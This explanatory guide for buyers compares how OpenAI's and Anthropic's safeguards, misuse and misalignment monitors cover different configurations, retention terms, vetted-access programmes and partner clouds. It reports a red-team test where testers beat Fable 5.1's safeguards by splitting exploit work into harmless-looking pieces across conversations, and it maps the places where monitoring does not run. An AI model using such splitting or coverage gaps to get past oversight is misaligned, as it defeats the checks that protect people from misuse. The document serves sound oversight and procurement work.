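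### Safeguards that need stored data, and safeguards that don't

Under Zero Data Retention, the developer still has to process a request to answer it, so it can run any check that finishes during that processing. It cannot review the text later.

| Safeguard | What it needs | With Zero Data Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Only the conversation in front of the model | No change |
| Classifiers and misuse monitor | The request and answer as they pass | Can run in full |
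| Misalignment monitor | The agent's reasoning and actions in a linked conversation | Can run while the conversation lasts |
| Warnings or bans after repeated alerts | A record that a check fired, without the text | Possible if the contract allows that record |
| Human review of a past conversation | The text | Impossible, unless the developer keeps what its checks flag |
| Spotting a harmful project split across many conversations | Text or summaries from all of them | Weak or impossible |

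The safeguards need this to work, but that doesn't establish whether a developer runs them for these customers. OpenAI gives different answers in its two cards.

In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI states clearly that it screens outputs for API customers whose data it doesn't store. The statement covers only outputs and only biological and chemical risk. The monitor also scans users' messages, so OpenAI probably screens these customers' messages too.

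The same card contains a broader claim that fits these customers badly. OpenAI writes that if dangerous help gets past every filter, its safeguards will let it detect the problem and respond, using both automated and human work, before the misuse leads to severe harm. It makes no exception there for Zero Data Retention. But if the monitor misses a dangerous answer in real time and nobody keeps the text, a human reviewer has nothing to find afterwards, and OpenAI would have to catch the same person on a later request.

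For Astra, OpenAI writes that the misalignment monitor preserves the company's existing Zero Data Retention commitments. So the monitor still runs for these customers, but they may not get an explanation when it stops a conversation. This could be awkward for a hospital whose agent stops halfway through updating patient records, because a customer with such sensitive data may learn less than others about what went wrong. The hospital should keep its own log of what the agent did.

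The passage on Astra's misuse monitor has no equivalent sentence. The only evidence there that the monitor covers Zero Data Retention customers is the phrase "for all conversations". OpenAI most likely screens their traffic, as it did for GPT-5, but a note in the table should record that the evidence is the general word "all".

Zero Data Retention is also easy to confuse with stateless requests, since OpenAI discusses both in the same passage. Zero Data Retention is a contract about storage, while whether a request is stateless depends on how the customer's software sends it. A customer with Zero Data Retention can presumably link her requests and keep the automatic stop. If she sends stateless requests, she gets at most alerts, perhaps without an explanation.

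### When Anthropic required storage

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 with a rule that it would keep all prompts and answers for 30 days. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the rule covered Anthropic's own surfaces and other companies' platforms, overrode existing zero-retention agreements and did not let customers opt out. Anthropic promised not to train new models on the data, to log all human access to it and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

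The reason is in the last row of the table above. A Hacker News comment quotes an AWS announcement that data storage lets Anthropic detect "patterns of misuse that are not visible from a single exchange".

A test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, provides some evidence for this concern. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for publicly known security flaws. Requests that stated the goal triggered the safeguards. In ten sessions, the testers instead split the work into pieces that looked defensive or educational and never showed Fable the target. Four of these sessions produced a working exploit, each time with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. In one of the four, Fable wrote some of the components in fresh conversations, where they were presented as unrelated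 development jobs.

A check that looks at one conversation at a time could not easily have caught that, but nobody tested whether 30 days of stored data would have caught it. Anthropic also plays down the result because its policy permits the individual requests and it expects weaker models to do about as well unaided.

The storage rule affected more than the two models. In an early version of its help article, Anthropic wrote that Zero Data Retention was not available in workspaces, Claude Enterprise organisations or third-party platforms "where Covered Models can be accessed", meaning the models under the rule. Forrester described existing agreements as void for traffic to the new models, but Anthropic's wording seems to go further. Read literally, it meant that a workspace with access to Fable 5 lost Zero Data Retention for all requests, including those to older models. Customers who wanted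 to keep it could continue using the older models, presumably in a workspace without the new ones.

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic dropped the requirement less than three months after the launch. The month before, OpenAI had announced Private Safety Processing, which is meant to monitor for safety without retaining prompts and outputs. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that Anthropic's replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, instead stores the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls entirely, and would reach enterprise customers from the autumn.

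Anthropic describes this arrangement as offering the same privacy as a zero-retention policy, but the customer still stores the data. Whether the safeguard works as well as the old one depends on who is misusing Claude. An honest company has good reason to keep the records and help investigate an employee's misuse, but a company that is itself the abuser controls the evidence. It therefore matters whether Anthropic's checks can read the stored data without the customer's cooperation, and whether the customer can delete it first.

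Anthropic required data storage for its most capable models for part of 2026, so anyone who used them that summer should check which terms applied at the time. The new system also arrived on a different date from its announcement. Anthropic has since rewritten the help article to cover a newer model, Fable 5.2, and to include a section on Zero Data Retention and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic says its policies for these models apply wherever it offers them, including on other companies' clouds. Anyone comparing Claude with Google's Gemini needs the equivalent terms from Google, with dates.

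### Daybreak: two sets of results for Astra

Vetted access changes what a safeguard blocks. OpenAI tested Astra on defensive security work with its standard safeguards and with Daybreak Blue, the less restricted setting it offers to defenders through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. On tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, Astra completed 2.4% with standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For cyber red teaming, meaning attacks on a system with its owner's permission, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

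GPT-5.6 Sol shows much the same pattern, rising from 5% to 90% on exploits and from 8% to 66% on red teaming. With Daybreak Blue, both models completed all the tasks in finding, analysing and patching flaws.

The scores measure how much of the work the model finishes, so a low score reflects the safeguards, not a lack of skill. OpenAI included the scores to show that its safeguards still allow defensive work, so it treats higher scores as better. Someone worried about misuse would see the 2.4% as the good result. The 92% in the appendix on dots is a block rate, so copying the numbers without their labels could mislead readers.

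Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of what OpenAI calls arbitrary cyber requests on a separate test, Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the programme allows authorised defensive work without allowing everything else. That seems a fair reading, although this rate doesn't show how much partial help the model gave.

The same system card can therefore support both "Astra won't write exploits" and "Astra writes exploits nine times out of ten", depending on the customer's access level. A claim about Astra's exploit refusals needs to name that level as well as the model and the surface.

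Customers who joined Daybreak didn't necessarily get the 92% version, because OpenAI began the programme's Astra access with "full production cyber safeguards". The Advanced Account Security requirement also means two colleagues on the same security team can get different answers, so the results of testing Astra through one colleague's account may not apply to the other's.

The programme also covers GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In the September appendix on these models, OpenAI writes that eligible Daybreak Blue users can use both with reduced cyber refusals, so a search for "Daybreak" has to continue past the Astra chapters.

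OpenAI's biology programme follows the same idea, but without before-and-after scores. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI sorts biological content into weaponisation, high-risk dual use and low-risk dual use. High-risk dual use includes detailed help with modifying or growing a self-replicating agent, which a vaccine laboratory might need as much as an attacker would. Under the special access programme that OpenAI was then building, the model would answer dual-use requests in detail but still block weaponisation.

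By the time of Astra, the biology programme was running for vetted organisations. OpenAI writes that neither of its programmes removes monitoring or permits the highest-risk kinds of help. So a claim that the misuse monitor runs on all conversations can still be true for a vetted customer, but a claim about what the monitor blocks needs a different entry.

### Fable and Mythos: one model under two names

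Anthropic gives the less restricted version for vetted customers its own name. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 redirected certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation (training another model on its answers) to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

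The September system card confirms the arrangement for the 5.1 versions, describing Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as "two configurations" of one model "sharing identical model weights". Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in high-risk fields. Some of those safeguards are looser in Mythos, which is for vetted individuals and organisations. Such exemptions date back to at least May 2025, when Anthropic wrote in its report on its ASL-3 safeguards (the protections it had begun applying against chemical and biological weapons) that its classifiers did not restrict some vetted users.

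Separate names ought to make a coverage table easier to fill in, and mostly they do. But Anthropic uses "Mythos 5.1" in three ways in the same card:

- In the summary, it is a product with "more permissive safeguards" than Fable in biology and cybersecurity.
- In the explanation of the tests, it is a configuration that "has no safeguards and reflects the model's underlying capabilities".
- In the chapter on harmful requests, where Anthropic distinguishes the names at all, it means the model on the API without a system prompt, and "Fable 5.1" means the model on claude.ai with a nearly final system prompt.

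"No safeguards" probably means that the testers had switched off the classifiers. It can't be literally true, because both versions have refusals trained into their weights. Those refusals interfered with some of Anthropic's biology tests, so Anthropic took several scores from an earlier helpful-only version. Anthropic also writes that Mythos relaxes "certain of" the safeguards for vetted customers. A vetted customer's cell should read "conditional", with a note naming the customer's programme.

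The programmes weren't all open at launch. On 1 September, Anthropic was relaxing the life sciences safeguards through its Life Sciences Verification Program, and said its Cyber Verification Program would include Mythos 5.1 "in the near future". Until then, it pointed security professionals whose work Fable blocked to the older Opus 5. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), published the next day, describes Mythos 5.1 as having more permissive safeguards for approved work in both fields, and as available only to certain US organisations. Some customers may already have had cyber access by another route, since Anthropic refers in the card to people with access to Mythos 5.1 for cybersecurity. Approval wouldn't have given a life sciences company looser cyber safeguards.

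Anthropic promises to state in each section which configuration it tested, and a reader has to use those statements and not the names.

| Part of the card | What Anthropic tested | Whose use it describes best |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber capabilities | Mythos 5.1, safeguards off, through the API | Customers with vetted cyber access |
| Cyber safeguards | Fable 5.1 with its classifiers | General customers |
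| Harmful requests, API column | The shared model with no system prompt or production safeguards | Neither product exactly; a lower bound for both |
| Harmful requests, claude.ai column | The model with claude.ai's instructions, still without production safeguards | People using claude.ai |

The difference between these rows is large. In a test based on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 produced a full working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts (98%), though the test version lacked some of the browser's defences. Anthropic reports no comparable score for Fable. Fable's classifiers fired consistently across the cyber capability tests, and on most interfaces the request then goes to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic concludes that Fable is about as capable as Opus 4.8 on these tasks. It would be wrong to cite the 98% in a report about Fable, or to treat outside testers' difficulties with Fable's classifiers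 as evidence about Mythos.

The harmful-request results are easier to misread because their labels don't follow Anthropic's naming rule. One table reports that "Claude Fable 5.1" gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time on the API and 99.53% on claude.ai, but under the rule in the chapter's introduction, the API result would be labeled Mythos. In this table, the column heading is a better guide than the row name to what each result covers.

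Customers can also use Mythos indirectly without being vetted. Anthropic offers every Claude Enterprise customer Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code for flaws and suggest patches for a person to review. The product seems to limit what people can do with the model, which may be a sensible substitute for checking each customer. The claim that "Mythos is only for vetted customers" therefore applies only to direct access. Anthropic doesn't say which classifiers run on Claude Security when it introduces the product in the card, so that column starts as "not stated".

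### Why developers make exceptions, and what they should disclose

Defenders have the strongest case for vetted access. A security team that finds fifty flaws may need working exploits to tell which ones matter, and standard Astra, with a completion rate of 2.4%, is nearly useless for that. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's classifiers will keep blocking some harmless or borderline work, because it chose a wide safety margin while it improves them.

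Biologists have a similar problem because OpenAI restricts, among other things, ordinary Astra users' access to help with troubleshooting respiratory virus experiments, which is routine work in some laboratories. CX Today points to companies with strict duties on data protection, regulation and sovereignty (which country's law governs their data). Storing their data elsewhere for 30 days may rule a model out for them.

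The main objection is that vetting checks a customer, while the risk comes from whoever is using the account. OpenAI accepts this in its threat model, which lists compromised accounts and use outside an approved scope as risks among trusted users. Requiring Advanced Account Security helps with stolen accounts but does less about an approved employee who starts using the account for unapproved work, which the developer needs monitoring to catch. OpenAI promises stronger monitoring for vetted organisations, but its description of the programmes leaves unclear whether a customer can have both vetted access and Zero Data Retention. It is worth asking about this directly, because the model would refuse such a customer less and there would be no stored text for anyone to review.

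A card that claims a safeguard for "all" users should disclose enough about its exceptions for a reader to judge what "all" means:

- which safeguards the developer relaxes, and which it keeps for everyone
- who qualifies, who checks them and what they must do to stay in the programme
- which models and surfaces the exception covers, and from what date
- test results with and without the exception
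- whether the developer stores these customers' data, where, and who can read it
- roughly how many customers or how much traffic it applies to

OpenAI does a good job of reporting its cybersecurity results and what stays blocked. Anthropic states clearly that Fable and Mythos share the same weights, and it names its programmes. Neither company gives a number when describing its exceptions. The closest they come is OpenAI's "limited set of organizations" and Anthropic's "vetted individuals and organizations".

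The number of customers with Daybreak Blue matters because the 92% result is a small qualification to Astra's refusals if fifty security firms have it, and a large one if fifty thousand accounts do. There is a good reason to keep the names of vetted customers private, since a published list would help attackers choose whose accounts to steal. But an attacker would learn almost nothing from a rounded count or a share of traffic, so that reason doesn't apply to them.

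## Checking cloud-partner endpoints

Customers arrange Zero Data Retention and Daybreak access with the developer. Someone who rents a model through Amazon, Microsoft or Google deals mainly with the cloud company, which also runs the servers. So the insurance buyer who read that "our classifiers block this content" has to check both companies' documents. She may not find out from either whether the claim covers the cloud endpoint, because each company can leave the other to explain how the safeguards work there.

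### Who hosts the model and who can see the traffic

In each AWS Region (a geographic group of data centres), Bedrock keeps a separate deployment account for every developer whose models it sells. According to AWS's data protection guide, the Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and the developers can't access them. OpenAI's staff therefore can't log in to see what a Bedrock customer is doing with Astra.

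Microsoft is more explicit in its data terms for "Azure Direct Models", a category that includes OpenAI's models on Azure. Microsoft says it hosts these models itself, makes no prompts or answers available to OpenAI, and doesn't let the models interact with any service the developer operates, such as ChatGPT or the OpenAI API. If that holds for Astra, a classifier on OpenAI's servers can't be checking an Azure customer's requests, though Microsoft could be running a copy of the classifier itself. This version of the terms dates from May 2026, before Astra existed, so a buyer should confirm that they apply to it.

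| | OpenAI's own API | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | OpenAI | AWS | Microsoft |
| Whose software checks the traffic | OpenAI's | A classifier flags traffic, but AWS doesn't name its maker | Microsoft's |
| Who can read flagged text from OpenAI's models | OpenAI | AWS processes it automatically, without human readers | Microsoft employees, unless the customer has an exemption |
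| Who can cut off the customer | OpenAI | AWS | Microsoft |

Google Cloud needs its own column because Amazon and Microsoft have quite different rules on who may read a customer's text, and neither company's rules are a guide to Google's. The column should stay blank, meaning unchecked, until the buyer has read Google's terms. "Not stated" means that somebody looked and found nothing.

According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS looks for breaches of its own terms and the model developer's. If it suspects one, it emails the address on the customer's AWS account, and it may suspend access to the model, or to all of Bedrock, if nobody replies. A company could therefore lose access because the email went to a former employee. The document doesn't describe AWS and OpenAI sharing bans, so someone OpenAI has banned from ChatGPT may well be able to start again through Bedrock.

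### What the clouds check, and what a customer can switch off

Azure has two systems for checking traffic. Its content filters, which Microsoft now calls Guardrails, check each prompt and answer as the model works and block harmful content above a set threshold. Its abuse monitoring looks for repeated behaviour that suggests a customer is breaking the rules. If it finds any, Microsoft may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for AI models to review first, and authorised employees where necessary.

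Microsoft developed both systems, according to its transparency note on Azure's OpenAI models. Microsoft describes them as checking for harmful content and for customers who misuse the service. Neither description covers an agent that goes beyond what an honest user asked for, so neither system belongs in the table as a misalignment monitor.

Customers can change both the content filter and the abuse monitoring. According to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, they can write their own filters with different severity levels but need Microsoft's approval to override the default filter. That answer is a reply to one customer, so it is weaker evidence than contract terms. Eligible customers can also apply for modified abuse monitoring, which stops Microsoft from storing text and having people review it. Microsoft may still run automated reviews as requests pass through, and may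 ask the customer to turn human review back on if it detects severe or recurring abuse. Microsoft warned in its abuse monitoring guidance that detection may be less accurate without human review.

These settings belong to whoever holds the Azure subscription. A hospital that buys an assistant from a software company gets that company's filters and exemptions but can't see them. The software company can check in its Azure portal whether Microsoft has turned off storage for abuse monitoring. The ContentLogging property appears with the value "false" if storage is off and doesn't appear if it's on. The hospital's purchasing manager could reasonably ask the company for a screenshot.

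On Bedrock, customers choose a data retention mode. AWS's *Data retention* ranks four of them from least to most permissive:

1. **none**: AWS stores nothing.
2. **default**: AWS follows the model's own rule, and may keep data to check for abuse.
3. **aws_review**: AWS may keep the text and have its staff review it.
4. **provider_data_share**: an older mode that once allowed AWS to pass text to the developer.

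Each model has a minimum data-retention mode, and Bedrock rejects a request if the customer's setting is below it. A setting that allows retention doesn't make every model keep data. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 permits "none", so AWS stores nothing from it for safety review even if the customer has chosen aws_review for another model.

For OpenAI's models, apart from the open-weight gpt-oss family, AWS keeps classifier-flagged traffic for up to 30 days. Eligible customers can ask their AWS account team for zero retention. AWS assesses each request by account and model, in coordination with OpenAI, so a customer's existing Zero Data Retention agreement with OpenAI may not carry over. Once AWS approves a request, "none" appears among the retention modes allowed for that model on that account, which the customer can check with one request to Amazon's bedrock-mantle endpoint. Setting "store"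 to false in a request doesn't guarantee zero retention, because AWS may still keep the text for safety review where the customer can't retrieve it.

A cloud provider can store flagged text in a different place from where the customer works. Amazon's page for Astra lists Frankfurt, Paris and three other European locations, but offers only "global" routing from them, so AWS may process a request anywhere in the world. AWS stores flagged text in the Region that processed the request. If a classifier flags patient notes that a Frankfurt hospital sends to Astra, the notes could therefore be stored on another continent for up to 30 days. Azure's global deployments can also process a request in another part of the world, but Microsoft writes that it keeps stored abuse-monitoring data in the geography that the customer chose.

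### How Bedrock's terms changed during 2026

Bedrock's terms on who can read a customer's text have changed since the spring, so a copy saved then is out of date. In April, AWS described its abuse detection as fully automated, with no human review, and said it might share classifier metrics with developers. AWS's main example of harmful content was incitement to violence, whereas OpenAI's misuse monitor checks for exploits and pathogens.

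In June, Anthropic's retention rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 began to apply on Bedrock. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers could use either model only if they opted into provider_data_share, which sent their prompts and answers to Anthropic to be kept for 30 days, with human review. For every earlier model on Bedrock, this data had stayed inside AWS.

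By October, AWS had taken over that work. It now says it doesn't share customers' content with developers, and that the old mode is a "legacy" setting that no longer sends anything to anyone. For Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, AWS retains all traffic, and its staff may review what a classifier flags. The abuse detection page no longer includes the sentence about sharing classifier metrics that was there in April. AWS may have stopped sharing them or only rewritten the page, so a buyer who cares should ask.

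AWS's support answer *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* still stated in April that Bedrock doesn't store customers' inputs or outputs. That is now wrong for some models, so the page that names the models is the better guide.

### The worked case: Astra on Bedrock

The first step is to search the Astra card for "Azure", "Microsoft", "Bedrock", "Amazon", "AWS" and "partner", including in the appendices, since OpenAI keeps adding to them. OpenAI mentions neither Azure nor Bedrock in the chapters before the safeguards, from the summary to the tests of dangerous capabilities. It lists only Codex, ChatGPT and the Responses API as places where the misalignment monitor runs, and it describes the misuse monitor without naming any products.

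The name "Responses API" is easy to misread here because Amazon also offers an interface called Responses. According to AWS's *Get started with OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna on Amazon Bedrock*, a developer can move an application from OpenAI to Bedrock by changing only the web address, the model's identifier and the key. The application's requests then go to Amazon's servers.

When OpenAI writes that it monitors the Responses API, it presumably means its own version. OpenAI's launch post supports this reading, because it lists "the OpenAI API" and the two clouds as separate routes to Astra. The post's passage on the monitor doesn't mention the clouds.

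According to Amazon's page for Astra, both Bedrock endpoints support Responses and Chat Completions. One of them, bedrock-runtime, also accepts Converse, an Amazon interface that the card doesn't cover. Amazon refers readers to OpenAI's Deployment Safety Hub, where OpenAI publishes the card, for more about the model, but OpenAI's list of monitored products doesn't include Amazon's.

OpenAI leaves Chat Completions out of its misalignment monitoring because Astra can't reason and call tools together there. A Bedrock developer can check whether Amazon's version has the same limit by sending one request that includes a tool, and should test Converse the same way. If the call works, OpenAI's reason for the exclusion doesn't apply to that interface.

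Two Amazon statements partly fill the gap. The October rule on flagged traffic covers "all OpenAI models" except the gpt-oss ones, so it includes Astra without naming it. AWS's *Take on your most ambitious work with GPT-6 Astra on Amazon Bedrock* confirms that the rule applies to Astra. It adds that AWS processes the flagged traffic "programmatically" and that using the model doesn't require customers to share data with OpenAI. So some classifier reads Astra's traffic on Bedrock, but the statements don't specify who made it, what it looks for or whether it can block an answer or only mark it for later.

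There is better evidence for the previous model. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna are now generally available* lists the models' protections as refusals, real-time misuse classifiers, continuous monitoring and action against accounts, and says that Bedrock provides these in addition to AWS's hardware security. It also says that OpenAI required AWS to keep the flagged traffic. This is close to a plain statement that OpenAI's misuse safeguards run on Bedrock for GPT-5.6.

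They probably run there for Astra as well, since OpenAI considers Astra the more dangerous model and has shown that it can impose conditions on Amazon. But a post about GPT-5.6 isn't enough evidence to fill in a cell for Astra. It is even weaker evidence about the misalignment monitor, which OpenAI called new when it released Astra.

The table uses the Astra card, OpenAI's launch post, the AWS and Microsoft terms described above, and the two clouds' launch material. It has a separate column for people who use Astra on Bedrock through Codex or ChatGPT Work.

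| Claim | Bedrock's own interfaces | Codex or ChatGPT Work, with Astra on Bedrock | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Stated, as part of the weights | Stated | Stated |
| Stricter refusals for accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| A classifier checks traffic for abuse | Stated by AWS | Stated by AWS | Stated by Microsoft, for its own filters |
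| OpenAI's misuse monitor can block an answer | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Activation classifiers can pause an answer | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Misalignment monitor runs and can stop the agent | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI's staff can review stored text | Excluded | Not stated | Excluded |
| The cloud's staff can review flagged text | Excluded, except for suspected child abuse images | Excluded, with the same exception | Conditional on the customer's monitoring terms |
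| The cloud can suspend the customer | Conditional ("may") | Conditional | Conditional |
| Reduced cyber refusals through Daybreak | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The misuse monitor is marked "not stated" although OpenAI writes that it uses the monitor "for all conversations". As with "production traffic" in the GPT-5 card, "all" may cover only the conversations that OpenAI serves. Only the company that runs the model can operate the activation classifiers, so on Bedrock or Azure that would be the cloud company.

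The "excluded" cells show a real difference between the routes. On its own surfaces, OpenAI can pass a suspicious account to a human reviewer. On Bedrock, nobody at OpenAI can read the stored text, and AWS writes that it reviews content only for models whose developer requires human review, which in October meant Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. If an Astra customer on Bedrock spreads a harmful project over several weeks, only software is checking for it. Customers with confidential but harmless work may consider the lack of human review the service's best feature.

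The middle column is the hardest to fill in. OpenAI says it runs the misalignment monitor in Codex and ChatGPT, but that isn't enough to mark the column "stated". The monitor needs the agent's reasoning and actions, and in this arrangement the reasoning takes place on Amazon's servers. OpenAI's app could send a copy to OpenAI, Amazon could run the monitor, or the monitor might not run at all. It is also unclear who would run the second model that Auto-review in Codex uses.

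The Daybreak row may soon change. In August, Amazon began offering eligible Bedrock customers two of the programme's models, the purpose-trained GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. If Amazon does the same with Astra, the row will become "conditional".

For Azure, Microsoft's launch post adds very little about OpenAI's safeguards and doesn't mention the misalignment monitor. Microsoft presents its own filtering, monitoring and access controls as a complement to OpenAI's work on the model, and says customers remain responsible for choosing and configuring controls. Microsoft began with a limited programme, and its abuse monitoring can differ for previews, so early customers should also check whether they were on preview terms.

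### Claude on Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft's platform

For Claude, the question is whether Anthropic's classifiers run on the partner's servers and which company says they do. AWS gives much more detail about Fable than about Astra, but most of that detail is about data.

| Claim | Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on Bedrock | Opus 4.8 on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Stated, as part of the weights | Stated |
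| AWS keeps traffic to look for abuse | Stated: all of it, for up to 30 days, with an exception for some customers | Excluded |
| A classifier flags traffic | Stated by AWS | Not stated in the rules for specific models |
| AWS staff may review flagged text | Stated | Excluded |
| Anthropic's staff can read the text | Excluded | Excluded |
| Anthropic's classifiers block or redirect a request | Not stated by AWS | Not stated by AWS |

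The exception is for customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced in September to replace its storage rule. On Bedrock, they get zero retention until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will keep all their Fable traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. As of October, the programme's option for customers to use their own storage and encryption keys was still only planned.

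Everyone else has to choose aws_review before Bedrock will run either model. A customer who read in September that Anthropic had dropped its retention requirement and then tried Fable 5.1 on Bedrock with storage off would have got an error. AWS's list also leaves out Mythos 5, which customers could use on Bedrock in June, and Fable 5.2. The safest way to find the rule for those models is to look up their allowed modes on the customer's own account.

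Redirection matters more to most users. Anthropic writes in its September card that when Fable's classifiers fire, the request goes to the weaker Opus 4.8 "on most interfaces". Bedrock may not be one of them, in which case the request might fail with an error, or the classifier might be absent. AWS's word "flagged" doesn't resolve this, since a classifier can flag a request without blocking it. The next step is to search Anthropic's card for the names of all three clouds and for "third-party".

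In the table, Claude needs separate columns for Google Cloud and Microsoft's platform, both blank at first. Anthropic's statement that its Fable policies also apply on other companies' clouds doesn't identify who runs the classifiers there. For Google Cloud, the buyer needs Google's terms for models from other developers, because Google's own model cards cover Gemini.

On Microsoft's platform, she should first find out whether Claude is an Azure Direct Model. Microsoft's promises about hosting, filters and not sharing prompts with the developer apply to those models. If Claude isn't one, she still has to find out who hosts it, and she can't copy anything from Astra's Azure column.

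### What to ask in writing

A question such as "Do you have all of OpenAI's safeguards?" invites a yes that means nothing, because OpenAI's safeguards differ between its own endpoints. It is better to name the model, the endpoint and the interface, and to send the same questions to the cloud company's account team and to the developer. For Astra on Bedrock, a buyer could ask:

1. Does OpenAI's misalignment monitor run on our Astra requests through Responses, Chat Completions and Converse? Which company operates it?
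2. If it detects a problem, can it stop the agent, and what error will our software receive?
3. Which classifiers flag our traffic, what do they look for, and do they block answers or only mark them for later checks?
4. Who can read the flagged text, and in which Region do you store it? Do you send OpenAI anything derived from it, such as counts or metrics?
5. If one of our users breaks the rules, can you block that person alone, or would you suspend our whole account?
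6. From what date are these answers true, and will you tell us if they change?

A dated answer that names the endpoint is enough to change a cell to "stated" or "excluded", with the letter in the notes. If the developer and the cloud company disagree, the cloud company's answer is probably better evidence of what runs on its servers, though the developer knows more about what the safeguard is supposed to do. A refusal to answer does not change the cell, but the buyer may reasonably count it against the supplier.

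She can check some of this herself, such as the allowed modes on Bedrock or the ContentLogging property on Azure. She shouldn't test the misuse classifiers by sending dangerous requests, because if the classifiers work, her company could be suspended.

Until the answers arrive, a "not stated" cell isn't evidence that the safeguard is missing. For example, AWS's abuse detection page doesn't mention "Astra" by name, but its rule for "all OpenAI models" covers it. OpenAI may also have required all of its safeguards on Bedrock in its contract with Amazon, which isn't public.

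The buyer still has to plan for the possibility that the system card's safeguards don't cover the endpoint. Microsoft advises Astra customers to give the agent credentials that open only what the job needs, limit it to approved resources, require a person's approval before consequential actions, and keep records of what it does. This is a sensible starting point on any cloud because these controls work regardless of who runs the classifiers.

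## Comparing how Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI state coverage

The insurance buyer who has written to Amazon and OpenAI about Astra may also have an offer for Claude. To compare them fairly, she has to put the same questions to each developer's documents. Otherwise a developer that admits a gap will look worse than one that never mentions the subject. Five questions cover most of it:

1. Does the developer list the surfaces on which it offers the model?
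2. Does it state where its real-time classifiers run?
3. Does it separate trained refusals from classifiers?
4. Does it name exclusions?
5. Does it state which configuration it tested?

Most of this section covers Anthropic's answers. The table at the end has only a few entries for Google and Meta, and none for xAI. As with Google Cloud earlier, a blank cell means that the item has not been checked and is not evidence about the company's safeguards.

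### Anthropic's reports of May 2025

Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, a tier of its Responsible Scaling Policy. With the model, Anthropic published two reports that were its first detailed statement of what its classifiers cover. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the general account, and the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives the evidence.

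The reports clearly distinguish the kinds of safeguard. The older ASL-2 standard includes training the model to refuse. ASL-3 adds "real-time classifier guards on both inputs and outputs", which are other language models that read the conversation as it happens and can block it.

Anthropic's reports are less helpful about which surfaces the safeguards cover. Anthropic's policy required it to document how its models would meet the standard in a "third-party partner's environment", where the safeguards may differ. In the general report, Anthropic answers this requirement with "Real-time classifier guards consistent across environments". That claim is broader than any OpenAI makes about partner clouds in the Astra card, although Anthropic doesn't name the partners. But the safeguards report lists the same requirement as "documented internally but not shared externally for confidentiality reasons".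 Because Anthropic published its conclusion without the evidence, a buyer in 2025 could have marked the classifiers as "stated" for Opus 4 on a partner's cloud, with a note that she had no way to check.

The other measures in that entry are weaker. Anthropic wrote that offline monitoring, which reviews conversations afterwards with slower and better classifiers, ran in all environments "with some technical implementation differences", but it didn't describe the differences. Elsewhere in the report, it wrote that retention and privacy limits applied to this monitoring, so customers whose data Anthropic didn't store presumably got less of it.

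The claim also covered only Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic deployed the classifiers. Anthropic wrote that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 had not approached the thresholds of concern. At first, the classifiers screened only for help with biological weapons.

Even classifiers that cover every surface can temporarily stop working. In a footnote to the safeguards report, Anthropic considers periods when its output classifiers are down and the model answers harmful questions instead of returning an error. It would treat such a period as somewhat worse than one in which a universal jailbreak was circulating, but it expected these outages to be rare. Few developers qualify their claims about "all traffic" this way, so a buyer could ask any supplier whether requests fail or go through when a classifier breaks.

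Anthropic also promised to keep an inventory of its models across surfaces, test whether the safeguards performed consistently on those surfaces, and review the safeguards before putting an existing model on a new kind of product. These commitments are sensible, but a promise to check for gaps doesn't establish that the safeguards cover any particular surface.

### Two words that mislead: "coverage" and "surfaces"

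In the safeguards report, "coverage" means the range of dangerous questions that the classifiers block. Anthropic reports three coverage results for biology:

| Test set | Share of prompts or answers blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a public set of questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 72.3% |
| Anthropic's own trial of attack planning | 100% |

Anthropic didn't expect to block everything in the first two sets, because their makers left out the most dangerous material. Anthropic's 100% is easy to confuse with OpenAI's claim that its GPT-5 monitor covers "100%" of production traffic. OpenAI's figure is the share of traffic that the monitor checks, while Anthropic's is the share of one test set that the classifiers blocked, which doesn't show how many customers have the classifiers. The Fable 5.1 card of September 2026 still has a section called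 "Safeguards coverage", which is about kinds of cyber harm.

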